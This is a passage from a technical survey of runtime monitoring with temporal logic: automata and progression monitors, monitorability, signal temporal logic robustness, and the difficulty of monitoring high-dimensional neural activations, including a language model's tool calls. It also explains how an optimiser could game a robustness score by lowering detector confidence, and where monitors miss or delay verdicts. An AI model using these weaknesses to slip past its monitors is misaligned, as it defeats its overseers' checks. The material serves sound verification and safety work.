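One way to build a monitor is to translate the formula into a state machine before the run. Bauer and colleagues start with two *Büchi automata*, one for the formula and one for its negation. A Büchi automaton is a state machine that accepts an infinite sequence if some path through its states visits an accepting state infinitely often.

An algorithm finds the states from which no accepting path can start, and discards them. The two machines can then process a finite trace one step at a time:

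- If the formula's machine has no state left to move to, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated".
- If the negation's machine has none left, no continuation can violate the formula, and the verdict is "satisfied".
- While both machines can still move, the verdict is "undecided".

A standard procedure then makes both machines deterministic, so each observation leads to exactly one next state. Combining the two machines and merging equivalent states gives the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula.

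Bauer and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem in C++ programs, where a thread may start before the program has initialised the objects the thread needs. The rule is $\neg\textit{spawn}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{init}$, meaning that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. Its monitor has three states: it begins in "undecided", moves to "violated" if a thread starts first, and moves to "satisfied" if initialisation finishes first. Later events cannot change either final verdict, so the monitor can stop once it reaches one.

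### Rewriting the formula after each step

The other way is *progression*. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Write $\varphi[s]$ for what remains of $\varphi$ after a step in which exactly the propositions in the set $s$ hold. The rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
p[s] &= \text{true if } p \in s \text{, otherwise false}\\
(\neg\varphi)[s] &= \neg(\varphi[s])\\
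(\varphi \lor \psi)[s] &= \varphi[s] \lor \psi[s]\\
(\mathbf{X}\,\varphi)[s] &= \varphi\\
(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi)[s] &= \psi[s] \lor \big(\varphi[s] \land (\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi)\big)\\
(\mathbf{F}\,\varphi)[s] &= \varphi[s] \lor \mathbf{F}\,\varphi\\
(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi)[s] &= \varphi[s] \land \mathbf{G}\,\varphi
\end{aligned}$$

and the constant "true" stays as it is. The rule for $\mathbf{G}$, for instance, evaluates the condition at the current step and keeps the whole formula for later steps. If the remainder simplifies to "true" or "false", the verdict is final.

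Here is the pedestrian rule over the first five frames of the two runs. Both runs have a confident detection in frame 2. The braking request comes in frame 5 in run A and in frame 6 in run B.

| Frame | Propositions that hold | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $\varphi$ |
| 2 | $d$ | $\varphi \land (b \lor \mathbf{X}(b \lor \mathbf{X}\,b))$ |
| 3 | none | $\varphi \land (b \lor \mathbf{X}\,b)$ |
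| 4 | none | $\varphi \land b$ |
| 5, run A | $b$ | $\varphi$ |
| 5, run B | none | false |

The detection in frame 2 adds an obligation to the original rule. Each frame without a request uses up one chance to meet it, and after frame 4 the run can comply only by braking in frame 5. Run A brakes in that frame, and its formula returns to the original rule. The table contains five different remainders, which are the five states of the compiled monitor.

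Simplification keeps the formula from growing with every detection. If frame 3 contained another confident detection, the remainder would include the obligations $b \lor \mathbf{X}\,b$ and $b \lor \mathbf{X}(b \lor \mathbf{X}\,b)$. Meeting the first also meets the second, so the monitor can delete the second. Amjad and colleagues note that repeated progression can make some formulas exponentially longer, although simplifying after each step keeps most practical ones manageable.

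Simplification also affects the verdicts. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts, provided that the monitor recognises every remainder that is bound to be true or bound to be false. If it misses some, its final verdicts are still correct but may come late or not at all. For example, the remainder $\mathbf{X}\,b \land \mathbf{X}\,\neg b$ is impossible, but a simplifier that only compares statements about the current step would find the contradiction one step later. The formula $\mathbf{G}(p \lor \mathbf{F}\,\text{false})$ means "always $p$", since "eventually false" can never hold. Once $p$ fails, progression leaves $\mathbf{F}\,\text{false}$ in the remainder at every later step, and a weak simplifier never removes it, so the monitor never reports the violation. Translating each remainder into Büchi automata makes simplification complete, but it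 is slow. The TRAC system, described in a later section, uses progression.

### Past-time formulas and direct checking

A past-time formula is easier to evaluate because everything it refers to has already happened. The pedestrian rule can take the form

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\mathbf{YYY}\,d \land \neg b \land \neg\mathbf{Y}\,b \land \neg\mathbf{YY}\,b\big),$$

which rules out any frame where a confident detection occurred three frames ago and no request has come since. Havelund and Peled, in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (2023), describe an algorithm for formulas of this kind. It stores the truth value of each part of the formula at the previous step, then calculates the current values from the smallest part upwards. The value of $\mathbf{Y}\,\varphi$ is the stored value of $\varphi$. The value of $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ is true if $\psi$ holds now, or if $\varphi$ holds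 now and $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi$ held at the previous step. Memory and time per step are both proportional to the length of the formula. For the pedestrian rule, the algorithm only needs five stored bits: the previous values of $d$, $\mathbf{Y}\,d$, $\mathbf{YY}\,d$, $b$ and $\mathbf{Y}\,b$.

This algorithm can report violations late for some formulas, because it reports a violation only once the past-time condition is false. For example, a rule might require that, from the third step on, $p$ held two steps ago. If $p$ is false now, the rule is bound to be violated, but the algorithm reports the violation two steps later.

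Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, work out when direct evaluation gives the same verdicts as a full monitor. They call a formula *intentionally safe* if every trace that makes a violation certain also contains all the steps needed to show it. A program can evaluate such a formula directly on the trace, without building an automaton, in time proportional to the trace length multiplied by the formula length. The pedestrian rule qualifies because, as long as no deadline has passed, braking in every later frame would satisfy it, so a violation is never certain before the frame that completes it. For runs that end, Brunello and colleagues prove that every formula consisting of "always" followed by a past-time condition qualifies. For endless runs, they give a test for whether a formula qualifies, which engineers would run once, before deployment.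 Its memory use is polynomial in the length of the formula, whereas the known test for full LTL needs exponential memory.

The saving depends on how the program checks the trace. An hour of driving at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames. Re-evaluating the whole trace after each new frame would require reading about 650 million frames in total, while an algorithm that stores the previous truth values reads each frame once. Checking from scratch is therefore better suited to recorded or short runs. On a continuous run, the test is the useful result because it shows whether the stored-value algorithm will ever give a late verdict. Brunello and colleagues also say that replacing a conventional monitor with direct checking substantially improved performance in their 2025 framework for early failure detection, which combines monitoring with machine learning.

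### What determines the size of a monitor

These methods derive the automaton, the remaining formula and the stored truth values from the specification, without taking the observed system as an input. A detector with a million weights therefore gets the same five-state monitor as one with a billion if the rule and its propositions are the same. Bauer and colleagues note that model checking, by contrast, has to explore the system's possible states, whose number can become unmanageable.

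Building the Büchi automata can still make the monitor exponentially larger than the formula, and making them deterministic can add a second exponential. An example by Havelund and Peled shows why a monitor sometimes needs a lot of memory. A trace consists of blocks of $n$ bits, and a formula whose length grows only with the square of $n$ requires the final block to match an earlier one. Before the final block arrives, the monitor must record which of the $2^n$ possible blocks have appeared. For $n = 10$, this takes 1,024 bits, and a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each of about $2^{1{,}024}$ possible records.

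Every LTL rule whose violations always show up in finite time has an equivalent form consisting of "always" followed by a past-time condition. Using this form doesn't remove the computational burden, because the past-time version of the block rule is exponentially long.

The rules people write in practice are usually far simpler. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for LTL formulas from a well-known collection of software specifications. For the 54 formulas that could receive a verdict, a monitor's number of states was about equal to the length of its formula. Similarly, the monitor for the pedestrian rule has $k + 2$ states when the deadline is $k$ frames.

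For a perception system, the monitor's size can also depend on the number of propositions and the number of tracked objects. A fully written-out automaton needs a transition from each state for every combination of truth values, so each state has 4 transitions with two propositions and 65,536 with sixteen. If the rule sets a separate deadline for each tracked pedestrian, the monitor needs a separate count for each, so its memory grows with the number of people in view. The size of the network affects only the labelling function.

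### Properties that never receive a verdict

A property is *monitorable*, as Bauer and colleagues define the term, if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. They call a trace *bad* if it makes a violation certain, *good* if it makes satisfaction certain, and *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is either good or bad. A monitorable property has no ugly traces. Let $p$ mean that the detector delivers its output on time:

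- **Always $p$** ($\mathbf{G}\,p$). One late output refutes it, but no finite run can confirm it, as with the pedestrian rule.
- **Eventually $p$** ($\mathbf{F}\,p$). One punctual output confirms it, but no finite run can refute it, as with "the car eventually stops".
- **Always eventually $p$** ($\mathbf{GF}\,p$), meaning that punctual outputs never stop coming. After any finite run, the detector could be punctual forever, which would satisfy the formula, or late forever, which would violate it. Every trace is ugly, including the empty one.

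The first two are monitorable and the third is not. Its compiled monitor has a single state, which always gives the verdict "undecided".

Such properties are easy to write by accident. The property "every confident detection is eventually followed by a braking request", written $\mathbf{G}(d \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,b)$, is also unmonitorable. The car could ignore a pedestrian for an hour without violating it, because the braking request could still come later. Bauer and colleagues examined a collection in which 43 of the 97 usable formulas could never receive a verdict.

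Amjad and colleagues compare stricter and looser definitions of monitorability. The loosest requires only that some trace leads to a final verdict. The formula $\mathbf{GF}\,a \lor \mathbf{X}\,b$ meets it, because $b$ at the second step makes the formula true. If $b$ is absent at that step, only the unmonitorable $\mathbf{GF}\,a$ remains, and further observation cannot produce a verdict. Havelund and Peled show how to mark each state of a compiled monitor with the verdicts still reachable from it, so that the monitor can report when none is.

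Even when a specification is monitorable, a particular run may never receive a verdict, so the absence of an alarm can mean different things. A run that satisfies "always $p$" remains undecided forever. Under "the speed always stays below the limit, and the car eventually stops", a run that remains undecided forever may either satisfy or violate the specification. For example, a car that drives forever at a legal speed violates it by never stopping, but the monitor never reports a violation.

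Some monitors give provisional verdicts in undecided cases. They evaluate the formula as if the run had ended and can change the verdict later. Amjad and colleagues show a weakness of this method with a light that flashes on and off. For the property "the light is on infinitely often", the provisional verdict is true if observation stops with the light on and false if it stops with the light off, even though the light behaves the same way in both cases.

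### Adding a time bound

A deadline makes the third property refutable. Instead of requiring $p$ to hold again eventually, the rule can require it at least once in every three consecutive steps:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(p \lor \mathbf{X}\,p \lor \mathbf{XX}\,p).$$

Three steps in a row without $p$ now prove a violation. The pedestrian rule applies the same repair to $\mathbf{G}(d \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,b)$.

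Requiring a punctual output within a fixed bound is stricter than requiring one "always eventually". If the gaps between punctual outputs grow without limit, the detector satisfies "always eventually" but breaks any fixed bound. The bound therefore has to come from the application, for example from the distance in which the car must stop.

The bounded rule still cannot be confirmed, because it begins with "always". Limiting "always" too, for example to the first 36,000 frames, guarantees a final verdict of true or false. The resulting formula contains only "next" and ordinary logical connectives, so its truth depends on a fixed number of steps and is known once they have passed.

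### What counts as one step

"Next" refers to the next observation in the trace, and the monitor's designer decides when to record one. Bartocci and colleagues call this notion of time "fragile". In their example, a green traffic light should be followed by red. If the trace also records a pedestrian pressing the button between the two, it appears to break the rule even though the lights behaved correctly.

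A neural network offers a wider choice of step, which could be one layer, one token, one inference call, one frame or one second. These units don't convert neatly into one another. For example, a language model can process a long prompt in one call and then need a call for each token of its reply. The choice of step can also change the verdict. Suppose an AI agent must log every payment in the step after making it. If each step is a complete action, a payment followed by a log entry satisfies the rule. If each step is a token, the same behaviour violates the rule because the log entry is not finished one token after the payment.

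The verdicts on the two pedestrian runs also depend on what counts as a step. The table below keeps the rule "within three steps" and changes only that definition. It assumes ten frames a second and a detector with 50 layers, whose propositions can be true only when the last layer finishes. When a step is one second, a proposition holds if it was true in any frame of that second.

| One step | Run A | Run B |
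|---|---|---|
| One layer | Violated | Violated |
| One frame | No violation | Violated |
| One change in the propositions | No violation | No violation |
| One second | Violated, unless another request comes in the next three seconds | The same |

If each layer counts as a step, the deadline passes before the network finishes the next frame. If the monitor records only changes, it merges the identical frames between the detection and the request, so run B's late request appears to come two steps after the detection. If each step lasts one second, the detection and the request fall into the same step, so the rule doesn't count the request.

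Changing the deadline can correct for a different choice of step. If each step is a layer instead of a frame, a three-frame deadline becomes 150 steps. This gives the original verdicts but increases the monitor from 5 states to 152. Formulas without "next" are less sensitive to the choice of step, because merging identical consecutive observations never changes whether they are true, but they cannot express a deadline in steps.

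A single pass through the layers also ends. If a monitor treats each pass as a complete trace, it can decide both "always" and "eventually" once the last layer has finished. The problem of endless runs remains for rules that refer to several frames.

*Metric temporal logic* gives each observation a timestamp and each operator a time interval, instead of counting steps. The formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[3,7]}\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to hold at some point between 3 and 7 time units from now, with $\varphi$ holding until then. The pedestrian rule could then require a request within 0.3 seconds at any frame rate. Signal temporal logic applies the same kind of interval to real-valued signals. The designer must still decide which moment the timestamp records. If the detector needs 80 milliseconds per frame, a deadline measured from when the camera takes the picture expires 80 milliseconds earlier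 than one measured from the detector's output.

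## Thresholds and degrees of satisfaction for real-valued signals

The pedestrian rule first compares each confidence with 0.8, then applies its temporal operators to the results. Confidences of 0.81 and 0.99 therefore lead to the same verdict, although a slight change in lighting could push the first below the threshold. Signal temporal logic (STL) includes the comparison in the formula, so a monitor can compute how close a run came to the opposite verdict.

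### Inequalities in place of propositions

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) combines the real-time logic MITL with a fixed mapping from signal values to propositions. MITL restricts metric temporal logic to time intervals of nonzero length, so a formula cannot require an event at one exact instant. The monitors accept signals of bounded length and *finite variability*, meaning that a proposition changes truth value only finitely many times in any finite period.

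The grammar of STL is close to that of LTL:

$$\varphi ::= \mu(x) \ge 0 \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \land \varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$$

Here $x$ is the list of signal values at one moment, and $\mu$ is a function that turns them into one number. For "confidence of at least 0.8", $\mu$ subtracts 0.8 from the confidence. The operators $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ mean "always" and "eventually" between $a$ and $b$ time units from now. There is no "next" operator because continuous time has no next moment (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

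In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that has to settle after a trigger. Its absolute value must always stay below 6. When the trigger rises, the absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. With $r$ for the moment when the trigger rises, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(|x| < 6) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}\,\big(r \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,600]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,300]}\,(|x| < 1)\big).$$

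Each inequality uses the values at a single moment, so the rule "confidence must not fall by more than 0.2 between frames" has no direct translation. Donzé and Maler acknowledge this limitation in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. An engineer can work around it by supplying the change in confidence between consecutive frames as another signal.

### From true and false to a margin

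In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals that both satisfy the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One signal clears the threshold comfortably, while the other clears it so narrowly that a small amount of noise makes it fail. To distinguish them, Fainekos and Pappas define *robustness* as a signed number.

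Donzé and Maler show how little the logic has to change. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "not" is a minus sign, "and" is a minimum and "or" is a maximum. "Always" is a minimum over time, and "eventually" is a maximum over time. Robustness keeps all these rules and replaces the +1 or −1 of each inequality with the margin $\mu(x)$. For a signal $x$ at time $t$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu(x) \ge 0,\, t) &= \mu(x_t)\\
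\rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t)\\
\rho(\varphi \land \psi,\, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi \rightarrow \psi,\, t) &= \max\big(-\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big)\\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}$$

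Suppose a detector reports confidences of 0.90, 0.82, 0.71 and 0.88 in four frames, and the rule is that confidence always stays above 0.7. The margins are 0.20, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.18, so the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.01.

### What the number guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a signal satisfies a formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the signal may do either. For example, a confidence of exactly 0.7 has zero robustness for both "above 0.7" and "at least 0.7", but it violates the first rule and satisfies the second.

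The size of the number limits how much the signal can change without reversing the verdict. Let $d$ measure the distance between two signal values, and let each inequality's margin be the distance from the current value to the nearest value on the other side of the threshold. If the robustness of $x$ is $\rho \ne 0$, then every signal $x'$ with

$$\sup_t\, d(x_t, x'_t) < |\rho|$$

gets the same verdict as $x$. The supremum is the largest change at any moment, so the guarantee covers changes at every moment at once, in any direction. In the four-frame example, all the confidences can change by less than 0.01 without affecting the verdict. A change of 0.02 in the third frame can reverse it, by lowering 0.71 to 0.69. The same drop in any other frame would make no difference, because robustness only describes the worst case.

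The actual tolerance can be larger than the computed robustness. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always either between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The margin is 1 for each range, so the robustness is 1. But the two ranges together cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2. The rule "always at least 0 or at most 0" has a robustness of zero for this signal, although no signal can violate it. The computed robustness never exceeds the actual tolerance. The two are equal for a satisfied formula built only from inequalities, "and" and "always", such as the four-frame rule.

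### The pedestrian rule with margins

In the running example, a braking request was simply present or absent. To give it a margin, suppose the control software requests a deceleration $a$ in metres per second squared (m/s²), and the rule requires at least 3. With $c$ for the pedestrian confidence, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(c \ge 0.8 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}\,(a \ge 3)\big).$$

Each braking request in runs A and B now has the value 3.5, and all other frames have the value 0. The implication's value in each frame is either how far the confidence is below 0.8 or the best braking margin in the next three frames, whichever is larger. The table covers the three frames whose deadlines fall within the recording.

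| Frame | $0.8 - c$ | Best braking margin, A | Best braking margin, B | Robustness, A | Robustness, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −3 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.04 | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimum over these frames is 0.25 for run A and −0.04 for run B. The signs match the earlier verdicts, but the sizes are misleading as measures of danger. Run B's robustness is only −0.04 because the smallest change that would remove the violation is a drop in confidence from 0.84 to below 0.8. The lack of braking does not affect this number. If the detector had been 99% confident and the car had braked just as late, the robustness would have been −0.19.

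This matters if engineers use robustness to improve a system. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2019) presents a tool that calculates how robustness responds to small changes in a signal, so that an optimiser can increase robustness. In run B, robustness rises if the confidence in frame 2 falls, but does not change with slightly harder braking. An optimiser that could change both signals would first lower the detector's confidence that there was a pedestrian.

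Robustness also does not measure how close run A came to missing its deadline. The car requested braking in the last permitted frame, and delaying the request by one frame produces run B. Yet the robustness for frame 2 would still be 0.5 if the request had come one or two frames earlier. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate *time robustness*. It measures how long each proposition's truth value has held or will hold, then combines these durations with the usual minimums and maximums. The result bounds how far events can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict.

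### Different units under one minimum

Run A's robustness of 0.25 is the minimum of its confidence and braking margins. If the engineer expresses deceleration in multiples of gravity (g) instead, the braking margin of 0.5 m/s² becomes 0.051 g, and the run's robustness falls to 0.051.

Both numbers give correct guarantees. The first covers changes of less than 0.25 in confidence and less than 0.25 m/s² in deceleration. The second covers changes of less than 0.051 in confidence and less than 0.051 g, or 0.5 m/s², in deceleration. Switching from m/s² to g keeps the sign the same but allows a larger change in deceleration and a smaller change in confidence.

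Dividing each margin by a typical error for its signal makes the margins comparable. With typical errors of 0.05 in confidence and 0.2 m/s² in deceleration, run A has a robustness of 2.5, so its verdict stays the same as long as each signal's error is less than 2.5 times its typical error. The engineer has to choose the typical errors, and robustness values from two systems are not comparable if these choices differ.

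### Evaluating a formula while the signal arrives

A formula whose intervals are all bounded needs only a fixed stretch of signal. Fainekos and Pappas calculate its length from the inside of the formula outwards:

$$\begin{aligned}
h(\mu(x) \ge 0) &= 0, & h(\neg\varphi) &= h(\varphi),\\
h(\varphi \land \psi) &= \max\big(h(\varphi), h(\psi)\big), & h(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) = h(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) &= b + h(\varphi).
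\end{aligned}$$

An exact robustness value for time $t$ is available by time $t + h$. For the trigger rule, the wait is at most $600 + 300 = 900$ time units after each trigger. For the pedestrian rule, it is three frames after each detection. The outer "always" in both rules has no end time, so the monitor keeps the smallest value so far, which can fall but never rise.

In Hebballi and colleagues' hardware checker, each operator in the formula adds one step to the wait. The checker works with true and false rather than margins, and it keeps a queue of recent time steps for each operator. For "a braking request within one to three frames", every new frame enters the queue as "maybe". A request changes any undecided entries from one to three frames ago to true. If there is no request, the entry from three frames ago becomes false if it is still undecided.

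Ulus (2026), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, argues that a delayed answer is often useless to a controller and therefore allows only past-time operators, which give an answer at every step. His method also avoids storing a long history. To check whether an event happened between $a$ and $b$ steps ago, the monitor marks the steps from $a$ to $b$ ahead as true each time the event occurs, so the answer is ready when those steps arrive. However, past-time operators do not reveal a missed deadline any earlier.

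A monitor can give useful information before the exact robustness value is available. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor that keeps a lower and an upper limit on the final robustness over all possible continuations of the signal. Here are the limits for the rule "confidence stays above 0.7 for four frames", given that confidence is always between 0 and 1.

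| After frame | Confidence | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | −0.70 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A negative upper limit makes a violation certain, and a positive lower limit makes satisfaction certain. If the third confidence had been 0.65, the upper limit would have fallen to −0.05, and the monitor could have reported the violation one frame before the end. The limits cover every possible continuation, however unlikely. A later section describes narrower limits that hold with a stated probability.

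### Keeping a sliding minimum

For a rule such as "always in the last three frames", the monitor needs the minimum value in a window that moves forward with every frame. Donzé and Maler's algorithm rescans the window whenever the minimum may change. They conjecture that the worst-case running time grows with the total number of samples multiplied by the number in a window. In their experiments it was usually lower, because the minimum often stays the same for long periods.

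A standard queue avoids the repeated scans. When a value arrives, the monitor deletes all larger or equal values from the back of the queue, because the new value is at least as low and will stay in the window longer. It then adds the new value at the back and deletes the front value once it falls outside the window. The front value is then always the window's minimum. The example below uses a window of three frames and adds two more confidences.

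| Frame | New value | Queue | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.71, 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.71, 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 |

Each value enters and leaves the queue once, so the average work per frame does not depend on the length of the window. The queue can still grow to the length of the window if the values keep rising. For "eventually", the monitor tracks the maximum in the same way.

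### A spike between two samples

A sampled signal can satisfy a rule that the underlying continuous signal violates, because the violation may begin and end between two samples. Robustness can exclude this if there is a limit on how fast the signal changes. Fainekos and Pappas assume that the signal never changes by more than $E(t)$ within a time $t$. They make the rule slightly stricter by widening the intervals for "always" and narrowing those for "eventually", to allow for events that fall between samples. If the sampled signal satisfies the stricter rule with a robustness greater than $E(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the longest gap between samples, then the continuous signal satisfies the original rule.

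For example, suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and the distance can change by at most 14 metres a second. At ten samples a second, it can change by at most 1.4 metres between samples. If the smallest sampled distance is 3.5 metres, the margin of 1.5 metres is larger than any possible change, so the car also kept its distance between samples. If the smallest is 3 metres, the margin is only 1 metre, so this test is inconclusive and would need faster sampling.

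The theorem requires the sampling step to be short compared with the rule's time intervals. In the simplest version of the condition, the step must be less than a third of the shortest interval. If the step is too long, an interval may contain no samples. An "always" over an empty interval counts as true, and its robustness is infinite because there is no value to limit it.

Distance is subject to physical limits of this kind, but a detector's confidence can fall from 0.9 to 0.1 between consecutive frames. The only safe value for $E(\Delta)$ is then 1, and the margin above a threshold of 0.7 cannot exceed 0.3, so the theorem gives no guarantee between frames. A rule about the detector's outputs doesn't need that guarantee, because there are no outputs between frames. But if the rule is meant to cover the pedestrian's presence on the road, the time between frames remains unchecked.

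### When the margin is not a distance

The perturbation guarantee depends on what the margin measures. Fainekos and Pappas define the margin as the distance from the current signal value to the threshold's boundary. Donzé and Maler define it as the output of the function $\mu$, so their guarantee covers changes in that output, not in the signals $\mu$ takes as input.

The output and the distance to the boundary differ even for a simple linear rule. Donzé and Maler use $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$ as an example. At the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, the left-hand side outputs 2. The distance to the boundary is this output divided by the length of the coefficient vector, $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, so moving the point 0.9 straight towards the boundary violates the rule. Fainekos and Pappas include this division in their formula for linear rules. For other convex regions, they calculate the distance by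 numerical optimisation.

A network's confidence is a highly non-linear function of its input, and the final softmax step alone distorts the margins. In a two-class detector, a confidence $c$ corresponds to a difference of $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ between the two scores that enter softmax. With a threshold of 0.7, a confidence of 0.99 has a margin of 0.29 in the output and 3.7 in the score difference. A confidence of 0.999 has margins of 0.299 and 6.1. The scores in the second detection can change much more before its confidence falls below the threshold, but its robustness is only slightly higher.

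Neither margin is a distance between images. Computing an exact distance would require finding the nearest image to which the network gives a confidence below 0.7, and there is no general formula for that. But if the network's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, an output margin $\rho$ guarantees that no input change smaller than $|\rho|/L$ reverses the verdict. With a margin of 0.2 and an $L$ of 1,000, the guarantee covers input changes smaller than 0.0002. Thresholds on activation vectors, which a later section covers, have the same problem, because even an exact distance between activations is not a distance between images.

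## Why a continuous, high-dimensional state is harder to monitor than a discrete one

A rule about a detector's confidence needs one threshold on one number. A rule about what happens inside a network starts from thousands of activations, which an engineer must first turn into statements that are true or false. The case for calling this harder than monitoring a discrete system has four premises:

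- A program's variables have names and meanings. Activations do not, so someone has to construct the propositions.
- Nobody can divide the activation space into cells and label each one, because there are too many cells.
- Comparing a new activation vector with labelled examples fails, because in many dimensions all distances become similar.
- Small changes push activations across thresholds, and the same input can give slightly different activations on different occasions.

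Two examples will test these premises. The first is a simple login protocol in which a client and a server exchange four kinds of message (login, request, reply and logout), and no request may come before a login. The second is one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For every token, the layer outputs 4,096 numbers (its activations). The rule is that once the activations indicate a dangerous request, the model must not call any outside tools.

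### Names and meanings

Each protocol message has a type field, so the labelling function only has to read that field. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a monitor for an ordinary system can often determine whether a property holds by reading the system's state. A pedestrian detector on the road has no such reference. Engineers also write safety requirements about objects and their positions, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes, but the vectors inside a network have no explicit meaning.

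The coordinates of a network's hidden state vector can be arbitrary. Suppose one part of a network computes $h = Ax$ and the next computes $Bh$. For any invertible matrix $R$, a developer could replace $A$ with $RA$ and $B$ with $BR^{-1}$. The result stays the same, since $BR^{-1}RAx = BAx$, but the coordinates of $h$ change, so a meaning attached to coordinate 7 in the first version would be wrong in the second. A ReLU between the two parts rules out most of these changes, though the developer could still reorder the neurons.

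A network's designer decides which output number stands for "pedestrian", but nobody decides what a hidden activation means. Some discrete systems also lack readable names. Sánchez and colleagues mention distributed systems with sparsely documented legacy components, and others that hide or remove event data for confidentiality. Even in those systems, someone once decided what each message means and could in principle be asked.

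### Counting the cells

The coarsest way to divide the activation space is to record only whether each neuron is on or off. For 100 neurons, this gives

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

patterns. A device that had recorded a billion new patterns every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 2,900. Cheng and colleagues describe a finer version with four intervals per neuron, which squares the number of patterns. For the Llama layer, recording only the sign of each number gives about $10^{1233}$.

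Cheng and colleagues describe a data structure, the binary decision diagram, that can check in time proportional to the number of neurons whether a pattern belongs to a stored set. Lookup is therefore easy, but almost all patterns have no label. A training set of 60,000 images supplies at most 60,000 patterns. If the monitor also accepts every pattern that differs from a recorded one in up to three neurons, it covers at most 10 billion, or about one in $10^{20}$ possible patterns.

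Networks may use far fewer patterns than this count allows. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the average number in a newly initialised network is far below the theoretical maximum, and finds that it stays low throughout training. The number of inputs also sets a limit. Each neuron in a first ReLU layer splits the input space along a flat boundary, and $N$ boundaries in $n$ dimensions create at most

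$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i}$$

regions. For 100 neurons, that is 5,051 regions with two inputs, about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ with ten, and the full $2^{100}$ with 100 or more. Engineers could therefore label every pattern of a small controller that reads only position and speed. For a network that reads camera images, the limit gives no help.

### What happens to distances

A monitor could instead give each new vector the label of its nearest labelled example. This works only if some examples are clearly nearer than others. Take two independent vectors $X$ and $Y$ whose $d$ coordinates all follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Each difference $X_i - Y_i$ has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up the $d$ squares gives

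$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } \|X-Y\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|X-Y\|^2} = \frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

This relative spread is 1 for $d = 2$, 0.08 for $d = 300$ and 0.02 for $d = 4{,}096$.

*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) shows that, as the dimension grows, the gap between the nearest and farthest neighbours tends towards a constant that depends on the number of points and not on the dimension, while the average distance keeps growing. The gap therefore shrinks only relative to the average distance. In 4,096 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 random vectors would be roughly 87 units from a given vector and the farthest roughly 94. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that, in practice, a small amount of noise is therefore likely to change which points are nearest.

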